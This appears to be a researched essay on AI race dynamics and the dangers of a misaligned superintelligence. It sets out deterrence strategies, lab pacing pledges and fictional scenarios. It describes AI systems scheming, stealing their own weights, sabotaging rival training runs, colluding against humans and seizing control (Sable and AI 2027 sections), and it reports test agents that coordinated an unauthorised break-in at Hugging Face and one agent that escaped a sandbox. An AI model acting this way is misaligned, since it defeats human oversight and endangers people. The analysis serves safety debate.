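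According to the same essay, the threat of attack creates a safety problem by giving a state a reason to hurry, since the state may be able to prevent an attack if it reaches superintelligence beforehand. Rehman and colleagues had argued that stopping is roughly as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses the project either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the leader and the attempt uses resources worth 5. If sabotage only destroys the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 95 percent of the time. If the attackers can also impose a penalty of 50, that threshold falls to about 63 percent. Actions at the top of the ladder could impose such a penalty, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

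Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project and would have reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept ignoring warnings, it would reveal its intentions. They doubted that any state would continue despite this. Their answer is reasonable for the early years of a race but poor for the last few weeks, when the leader has already paid for its protection and extra safety tests would give rivals more time to attack.

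Early threats, by contrast, are hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND among others, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as AI development. They think a visible intelligence explosion might lead a government to take risks like those the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. Threats of force would then be most believable when the leader had almost finished and little time remained.

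### American strategies in 2026

In a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND researchers advise the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, rather than commit to one plan. Under this "Freedom of Action" strategy, the government would invest in AI safety, monitor frontier AI at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernise its security agencies and prepare emergency plans.

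The RAND paper also describes seven more definite strategies, which would treat foreign projects very differently.

| Strategy | American frontier AI | Foreign projects |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The United States leads development | The United States suppresses them |
| Co-development | The United States leads a consortium that includes China | Members pool chips and share control |
| Preparedness | Development continues under voluntary commitments | They continue, with informal coordination |
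| Moratorium | Development halts above set limits | They halt too, and inspectors check |
| Deterrence | The United States halts its own work above set limits | The United States prevents them or, if necessary, destroys them |
| Continuity of society | Prevention has failed, and some people retreat to protected settlements | Prevention has failed |
| Acceleration | Companies compete and improve safety as they go | They continue as competitors |

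In RAND's version of deterrence, unlike MAIM, the United States would stop its own frontier work before threatening anyone else's. A rival would still resent the threat, but it would have less reason to fear that the United States was trying to eliminate its competition.

The right choice depends on things nobody yet knows. A unilateral strategy may make sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it, but no one can dictate terms to the rest if the technology spreads too easily. The RAND researchers also want to know how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can agree to restrain themselves, and whether controls on technology can suppress a rival's programme.

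Keeping every option open is difficult because some options undermine others. China can't know whether the United States is improving its ability to disable foreign projects as a last resort or to prepare for dominance. Some options also expire, since co-development will appeal much less to China once the United States is far ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

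In a second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course development takes. They take no side on the speed of the race. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. If that worked, a government would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to launch a preventive attack.

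Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argued that the United States should avoid provoking a race. It might lose, since at most one side can win. A race might also lead to war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so both sides could expect to win. A losing state might be tempted to let machines make nuclear launch decisions. Whichever country finished first might lose control of what it had built.

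Rendall and colleagues also doubted that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the United States won. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack in the meantime, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. It also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues saw little sign of this in the Trump administration.

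China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't see China openly talking or behaving as if it were trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if officials fear China. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

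This evidence is mostly about what China does in public, so it can't rule out a secret project. The small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't settle whether there is a race, because ordinary commercial competition would produce it too. But even if there is no race yet, the United States could start one by acting as if it had already begun. Hanson had the same worry about AI projects in 2008.

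Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States should share what it learns about controlling AI, even with China and even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. An American method that kept a Chinese superintelligence under control would protect the United States from one of the worst consequences of coming second. It wouldn't protect Americans from what the Chinese government chose to do with the AI, and it might help China build a more capable system sooner.

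## What a superintelligence outside human control would do to other AI projects

Sharing a method for controlling AI helps only if the method works. If developer A builds a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals A did not intend, the AI decides what happens to the training runs at developers B and C.

Suppose B is halfway through a nine-month training run when this happens. A's AI could have good reason to stop that run even if it had no hostility toward anyone. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more energy, chips and land. People could compete for those resources at first, but a superintelligence would soon outmatch them. A second superintelligence could keep competing indefinitely, and could undo whatever the first had built. B's model can't do this yet, but it might be able to when the run ends in four and a half months, so stopping it will never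 be easier than it is now.

Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act rests on similar reasoning, but in it a careful developer stops the other projects. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument about misaligned AI to its extreme. In this account, the first such AI maps its rival's data centres and backups, destroys them all in a single strike, and makes the result look like an ordinary technical failure. Even if most AIs would rather cooperate, one set on destroying its rivals forces all the others to attack first.

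The last step of the argument doesn't follow, because one aggressive AI gives the others a reason to attack it, and perhaps to ally against it, but not to attack one another. The rest of the argument is hard to test, because training runs also fail on their own.

### Sable's campaign against its competitors

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares turned the argument into a story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide of the same title recounts how a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and tests it overnight on 200,000 chips. Sable uses part of the night to plan how to escape its constraints. After Galvanic releases it to corporate customers, Sable steals its own weights and runs an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips.

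Sable first interferes with the next model from its maker, Galvanic. Galvanic is preparing a smaller version called Sable-mini, and Sable breaks in and replaces the new model's weights with ones it has designed. Galvanic then sells Sable-mini to the public without knowing that it works for Sable.

About five months after that release, competing AI projects become Sable's main concern. It corrupts rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into newly made chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection.

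Sable then arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Sable-mini needs an hour of computation to design each patient's treatment, so humanity devotes every AI chip in the world to running Sable-mini. That would leave no chips for any remaining training run, including the ones Sable couldn't reach. The virus also kills a disproportionate number of AI researchers, many of whom caught it at a conference in San Francisco.

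Sable isn't yet superintelligent when it does any of this. Further training might change its goals, so it can't safely make itself smarter until it solves that problem, which takes three years. When it needs a better biologist, it builds a narrow version of itself that is "lobotomized so as to follow orders", according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI in this position faces a risk from its own successors as well as from B's model, since either could have different goals and greater abilities.

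Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations. They predict only the ending, in which humanity has no chance against a superintelligence that developers built in a competitive race. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program so much stronger than any person that you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. But the comparison doesn't help predict B's fate, because people could lose whether the AI corrupted B's run, took it over or let it finish.

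*Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, a note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why Sable, the AI in the book's story, has no equal. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that AI will cross some boundary like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and that one system will cross it before the rest. They point out that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class when it was released, and admit that a story full of AI factions would have been harder to write. They think several AIs pursuing power at humanity's expense would be about as bad for people as one, so their argument doesn't depend on the boundary.

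ChatGPT is an awkward example for them. It gave OpenAI a real lead, but other companies caught up, and OpenAI had no way to stop them.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a different story in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race with 20 percent of the world's computing power for AI. The other American companies together have 50 percent, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has 10 percent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a misaligned AI that does research better than any person and secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying but inconclusive evidence of this, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings.

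In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of the American government and becomes superintelligent. By then DeepCent has its own misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, which recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, but doesn't warn anybody. The two AIs agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own side to build weapons to match the other's.

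In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which America and China will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It waits until it is sure of success, then kills nearly everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to a weaker but more transparent design, which shrinks its lead over DeepCent. To protect that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to end the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. Another 20 percent stays out of OpenBrain's hands because it is too scattered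 or too hard to secure. The lead still disappears by December, but the extra computing power slowly restores it.

The trailing companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under new management that also includes government officials. These terms are fairly comfortable for B's executives, but less so for shareholders who expected a full price.

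OpenBrain then builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. DeepCent has no time to do the same, so DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. It secretly offers to betray China if Safer-4 gives it something in return. Safer-4 gets rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, plus a few percent more for letting Safer-4 replace the Chinese government if it wants to. The AIs again design a Consensus-1, this time to enforce their bargain, along with chips that can run nothing else. Their governments approve a public treaty that hides the real one from China. In 2030 China's AI systems help bring down its government.

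In both endings, the weaker AI, DeepCent-2, does better than its owners. Either its goals survive in the successor or it receives a share of space, while the Chinese government loses everything.

A close rival is also useful to a misaligned AI for a while. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running because China is close behind, and the American military gives Agent-5 control of weapons because Agent-5 warns about China's weapons. If Agent-4 had ruined DeepCent's training run in September 2027, OpenBrain would have lost its best reason not to stop and investigate Agent-4. This is a serious problem for the view that a misaligned AI would attack its rivals at the first opportunity.

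The names, dates and votes are invented, and the authors think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. But they argue in an appendix that treaties of this kind could work, because once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals in a written specification, they can also give it the terms of a treaty.

The appendix also explains why neither side would cheat halfway through. If a country breaks the agreement when 30 percent of each country's computers already run the treaty-bound AI, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that enforce the treaty, as well as all of its adversary's. A small hidden data centre would be little use, because the treaty-bound machines at home would track it down. The process is most vulnerable at the start, when the treaty-bound share is still close to zero and each side has to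 trust the other's claims about what its new chips do.

### When a bargain beats a fight

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2019 that AIs would probably find it much easier than people to coordinate, for example by merging into a single agent with their combined goals. Two AIs could in principle replace themselves with one system that had no divided loyalties, unlike merged companies, whose employees still pursue their own interests.

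Political science offers a reason for AIs to strike a deal rather than fight. James Fearon argued in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that fighting destroys things both sides value. Some division of the spoils should therefore be better for both than a war, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree on such a division.

Suppose A's AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict with B's AI, and the conflict would destroy 20 percent of the resources they both want. The winner takes the remaining 80 percent. If they fight, A's AI can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total, and B's can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Any agreement that gives A's AI between 48 and 68 percent, and B's the rest, is at least as good for both as fighting.

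The range moves as A's AI gets stronger.

| A's chance of winning | Share a conflict destroys | A's expected share from fighting | B's expected share from fighting | Shares B could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 48% | 32% | 32% to 52% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% to 2% |

When A's AI is almost certain to win, the least that B's AI would accept falls to almost nothing. B's AI could still get a fifth of everything if a fight would be destructive enough, because A's AI would give up a share to avoid the damage. In the last row, A's AI is sure to win with little damage, so it has little reason to offer more than 2 percent.

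An unfinished training run is even more vulnerable, because corrupting a half-trained model's weights takes almost no effort and the model can't retaliate or negotiate. This partly reconciles the two stories. Sable attacks training runs before they produce anything that could bargain, whereas DeepCent-2 is already superhuman and backed by a country's chips and weapons when the talks begin. If A's AI works as these stories suggest, B's run is in most danger before it finishes.

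Secrecy can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose B's AI has a hidden weapon and puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, while A's AI still puts its own at 60 percent. B's AI won't accept less than 56 percent of the resources, and A's won't accept less than 48. Those demands add up to 104 percent, so the two AIs fight. B's AI could describe the weapon, but that would let A's AI prepare for it. A's AI would also suspect a bluff, because B's would gain by claiming to have such a weapon whether or not it did.

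Unenforceable promises cause a different problem. Suppose both AIs know that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 95 percent over the next six months. A's AI could then expect 76 percent from a fight, so it would break any agreement that gave it less, leaving B's AI with at most 24 percent. B's AI can get 32 percent by fighting today, so it attacks at once, even though both would have preferred, say, a lasting 55–45 split. Rapid self-improvement makes this worse because it can change the balance of power within weeks.

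A jointly designed successor solves the second problem because afterwards neither AI exists as a separate party that could grow stronger and break the agreement. But if both goals call for as many resources as possible, and the successor adds them with weights of 55 and 45, it will use everything for the first goal, where each unit of resources counts for more. To get a 55–45 split, the two AIs would have to write the split into the successor, much as Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do when they divide up space.

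To merge safely, the two AIs must also know how to give a new AI exactly the goals they want. Sable lacks that knowledge for three years, so it couldn't safely merge with a rival during that time. Agent-4 has it by late 2027. A misaligned AI has more reason to bargain with a rival, rather than sabotage it, once it has solved this problem.

### Whether the AI could act in time

A misaligned AI might want to stop a rival's training run long before it can do so safely. Suppose project A's AI expects to control everything eventually unless project B finishes its run. B has a 30 percent chance of finishing, and its AI would then take half, so leaving B alone reduces what A's AI can expect to control by 15 percent. Sabotage would remove that risk, but people might notice and shut A's AI down. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 15 percent.

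The prospect of a bargain makes waiting even more attractive. If A's AI expects to keep 90 percent in a deal with B's, it gives up only 3 percent by leaving B alone, and sabotage makes sense only if people are very unlikely to notice. Good security at B's data centre can therefore deter attacks as well as block them, because it makes people more likely to notice a failed attempt.

Hidden rivals are another obstacle. Sable can't reach isolated military laboratories, and A. Nobody's attacker has to wait until it can destroy every backup. But a hidden project may be too small to matter. *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5 percent of the former computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast. At that rate, B would need seven and a half years to complete the second half of its nine-month run. An AI that already controlled most of the world's chips could ignore B for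 some time without much risk.

Some safety schemes rely on one AI to police the others. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, Shulman explained that this could fail if all the AIs would like a takeover and can act at the same moment, because none of them would have a reason to intervene.

The chance that at least one AI reports a plot depends on how alike the AIs are. Suppose each of five AIs has a 90 percent chance of joining a plot instead of reporting it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 41 percent. If all five come from similar training and always make the same choice, the chance is only 10 percent. Since the leading companies use similar methods, the true figure is probably closer to 10 percent. People would also have to believe the AI that reported the plot.

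*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which a rival AI acts as a check on the leading one. OpenBrain, the leading company, has two American competitors that are each only a month behind. They merge, and the president orders the merged company's AI, Elara-3, and OpenBrain's Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The government still concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down. It then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the competitor, which leaves the original leader's project short of chips.

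The check works, but only after Agent-4 has allowed Chinese hackers to steal its weights. The stolen copy joins the Chinese AI instead of fighting it, in what the scenario calls a "corporate merger", and later copies spread around the world. Agent-4 then offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

Stealing the leading project's AI is normally the fastest way for a trailing project to catch up. But if that AI is misaligned, the stolen copy has the same goals as the original. Both projects would then be running the same AI, which has no reason to treat the trailing project as a rival and may benefit from its chips.

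### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about how AI agents treat other companies comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

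In an independent investigation published the same month, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, according to the introduction to Christiano's lectures.

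METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. They weren't trying to stop a rival, and Hugging Face wasn't one. An agent whose only goal is a good score on a test lasting a few days has no reason to act against a rival model that will be ready in four months.

The incident shows that hundreds of copies of an AI can organise an attack on an outside company without their developer's permission. A group like that could presumably attack another laboratory if its computers held something that would raise the group's score. But Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, so it fell well short of the invisible strike that A. Nobody describes.

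Christiano made the break-in at Hugging Face central to the three Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He thought that training AI to get high scores increasingly teaches it to cheat, lie and manipulate people. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, with two important differences. The agents didn't treat humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

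Without that second element, an AI would have no general motive to stop rival projects, so Christiano's comparison is better evidence about the means of a takeover than about the motive. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he has called the harm from this and similar incidents "very small-scale" and that he worries about what more powerful systems with broader training would do.

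Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them, any more than one person could stop the American military. This definition doesn't require a single AI to defeat all the others first. He saw a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months in his first lecture, or six to 18 months in his second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

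Christiano's alarm had grown quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. By November he thought sustained acceleration of AI progress was about two-thirds likely, up from 50 percent two months earlier. He cited AI's advances in mathematics that October and its success rate on a test built from ten-hour freelance jobs, which had risen from under 2 percent to about 40 percent in a year. These results are good evidence of growing ability, but they don't show what a more able system would try to do. Christiano also said three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's data and reached a similar conclusion about acceleration, but couldn't publish the results.

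Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry about a laboratory building a very powerful AI and then delaying its use for safety reasons. Christiano thought security at the leading laboratories was so weak that there was a good chance the AI, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A rival that ran the stolen weights would be using the same AI that its developer had considered too dangerous to release.

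## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do, 2025 to 2026

A developer that holds back a dangerous AI can't stop a less careful rival from releasing a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by changing their safety rules so that how careful they have to be depends partly on what their competitors do.

### Rules that refer to competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

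Making a safety pledge depend on what rivals do makes sense when the danger is misuse. If developer C already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, a criminal whom developer A turns away can go to C, so A's refusal protects fewer people than it used to. Such a pledge makes much less sense for an AI that might escape its developer's control, because A's AI would be an additional danger however badly C had behaved.

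The provision limits how much a leader can lose by being cautious, since a reckless follower can't keep an advantage from lower safety standards for long. A follower that expects the leader to match its standards also has less to gain by lowering them. But if every developer adopted the same provision, the least careful one near the frontier would set the standard, and the others would only have to stay slightly above it.

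In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause only if it had a "significant lead" over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Suppose developer A is 120 days ahead of developer B and regards a 90-day lead as significant. If A pauses, B has no duty to do the same. If B keeps going, it can close enough of the gap in 30 days to release A from its promise. A also has a commercial reason to underestimate its lead, because a short lead frees it from the duty to stop. In a close race, the rule doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and close races were the most dangerous kind in the 2013 race model.

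According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October. He also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Each company that believes this will see its rivals' progress as a threat to safety. Amodei later took a milder position, writing that a company can raise the industry's standards without leading it, though less powerfully.

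### What restraint has cost

Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026, but the public couldn't use it until June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei cited this four-month delay in October when he defended the company's record. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safeguards against criminal hacking weren't ready, so it let only a few partners use the model, to strengthen their cyber defences. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

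That lead was in models customers could buy. Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research for those four months, and rivals had little chance to distil a model they couldn't access. The delay may therefore have cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue without slowing its progress towards superintelligence much. However, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

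The next delay affected training itself. In a filing on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first stage of training, "for more than a month". Tech Trenches also quotes the filing's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so it is better evidence of a delay than an Anthropic blog post.

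On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security work hadn't progressed enough. He said no incident had prompted this. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues, held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

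If Anthropic's capability doubles every four months and the six weeks are entirely lost, its best AI will be about a fifth less capable on any later date than it would otherwise have been. The true loss is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay.

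According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after one of its agents escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage but didn't say how large. It also had less choice than Anthropic did in November, because continuing after an escape could have harmed it more than stopping.

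Outsiders can check very little of this, because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule and won't see pretraining start in January. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is reassuring if the worry is that a company will secretly keep training, but less so if the worry is that the original date was never realistic.

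METR researchers had inside access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80 percent of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so the public still can't check much of the reasoning.

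Restraint can also bring a company benefits that offset its disadvantages. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, but being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company running this race is still racing to superintelligence, and that others follow it in both races.

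### From a letter to draft laws

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think Anthropic wanted to slow down. Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic would never have to keep a pledge that applied only if every rival joined.

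In July, 1,134 staff at laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter, which Constantin counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. Employees can't commit their companies to anything, but a training run needs them, and OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 that they could reverse a board's decision by threatening to leave. Chief executives can also see from the letter that staff at rival companies share the concern, which should make a common slowdown seem a little less far-fetched.

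In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first, since the other two need governments.

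Other companies were surprisingly supportive. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for an American law, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, summarises:

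1. Frontier companies assess a new model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models and can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone uses it to improve future models.
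5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safety and security, even if they pose no imminent danger.

Anthropic also adopted a small version of the fourth principle as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

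OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The proposal calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to test whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI also rejects the idea of a race with a single winner and says it wants competition in which many companies can do well.

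That last statement should reassure OpenAI's rivals, but OpenAI didn't say what it would do with them if it became the sole winner anyway. A developer deciding how fast to race needs to know what would happen to it if it lost. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

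| Rule | What it measures | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a model advances the frontier | The end of its training | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amodei's legal wait | How much more capable a model is | A significant increase | A government agency, which could lengthen the wait | Companies at or near the American frontier |
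| Amodei's thresholds | Capability, safety and security | Too much capability for the safeguards | A government agency | Companies at or near the American frontier |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests | A threshold OpenAI hasn't set | Nobody yet | Every frontier laboratory that agrees |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. (The typical probability here is a geometric average, and real models predict fragments of words.) Perplexity is a sensible starting point because it takes little computation and works for very different kinds of models. But the score depends on the text, and a developer could lower it by training on that text. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in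 what they can do after being trained to use tools and work through long tasks. An agency that relied on perplexity alone could miss much of the progress that matters for automating research.

### What a waiting period does to a lead

Suppose A is 120 days ahead of B, only A waits, and each wait is entirely lost time. With 14-day waits, A is still eight days ahead after eight new models. With 60-day waits, its lead is gone after two. With 90-day waits, A is 30 days ahead after the first model and 60 days behind after the second. This helps explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and recommended 60 to 90 for everyone.

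If everyone waits, the leader keeps its lead in time, because A and B lose the same number of days for each new model. Progress also compounds more slowly. The next table assumes that each new generation of models doubles capability and takes 90 days to build without a wait.

| Wait everyone observes | Time per generation | Growth in capability over a year | A's advantage with a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
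| None | 90 days | 17-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 14 days | 104 days | 11-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 60 days | 150 days | 5.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 90 days | 180 days | 4.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

If A and B both wait 60 days, B is still 120 days behind, but A's AI is less than twice as capable as B's. B could more easily defend its data centre and would have more to offer A in a deal.

A fixed wait has a bigger effect when AI research accelerates. Suppose the first new generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six generations then take 177 days without a wait, 261 with a 14-day wait for each, and 537 with a 60-day wait. The 14-day wait makes the first generation 16 percent longer, but it makes the sixth, which would otherwise take less than three days, about six times as long. With that wait, new generations can't come less than 14 days apart, however good the AI becomes.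 Amodei had this limit in mind when he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that once full recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would put the AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 days, and he considers even that optimistic. His calculation doesn't address what people could do with the 84 days. If they found a dangerous flaw in one model during a wait and stopped development there, they would gain much more time than the wait alone provides.

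A rarely loses the full length of a wait in practice, because it still has its staff and its previous model. If they keep up half the normal pace, each 14-day wait sets A back seven days, and a 120-day lead lasts through 17 waits. The exemption for safety research could reduce the delay further, because methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and that Amodei didn't say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log.

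Waiting alone could also backfire. If A sells its new model to customers during the 14 days, B might use it for research before A does. To prevent this, A would also have to keep the model off the market, or rely on a law that stopped B from using it too.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

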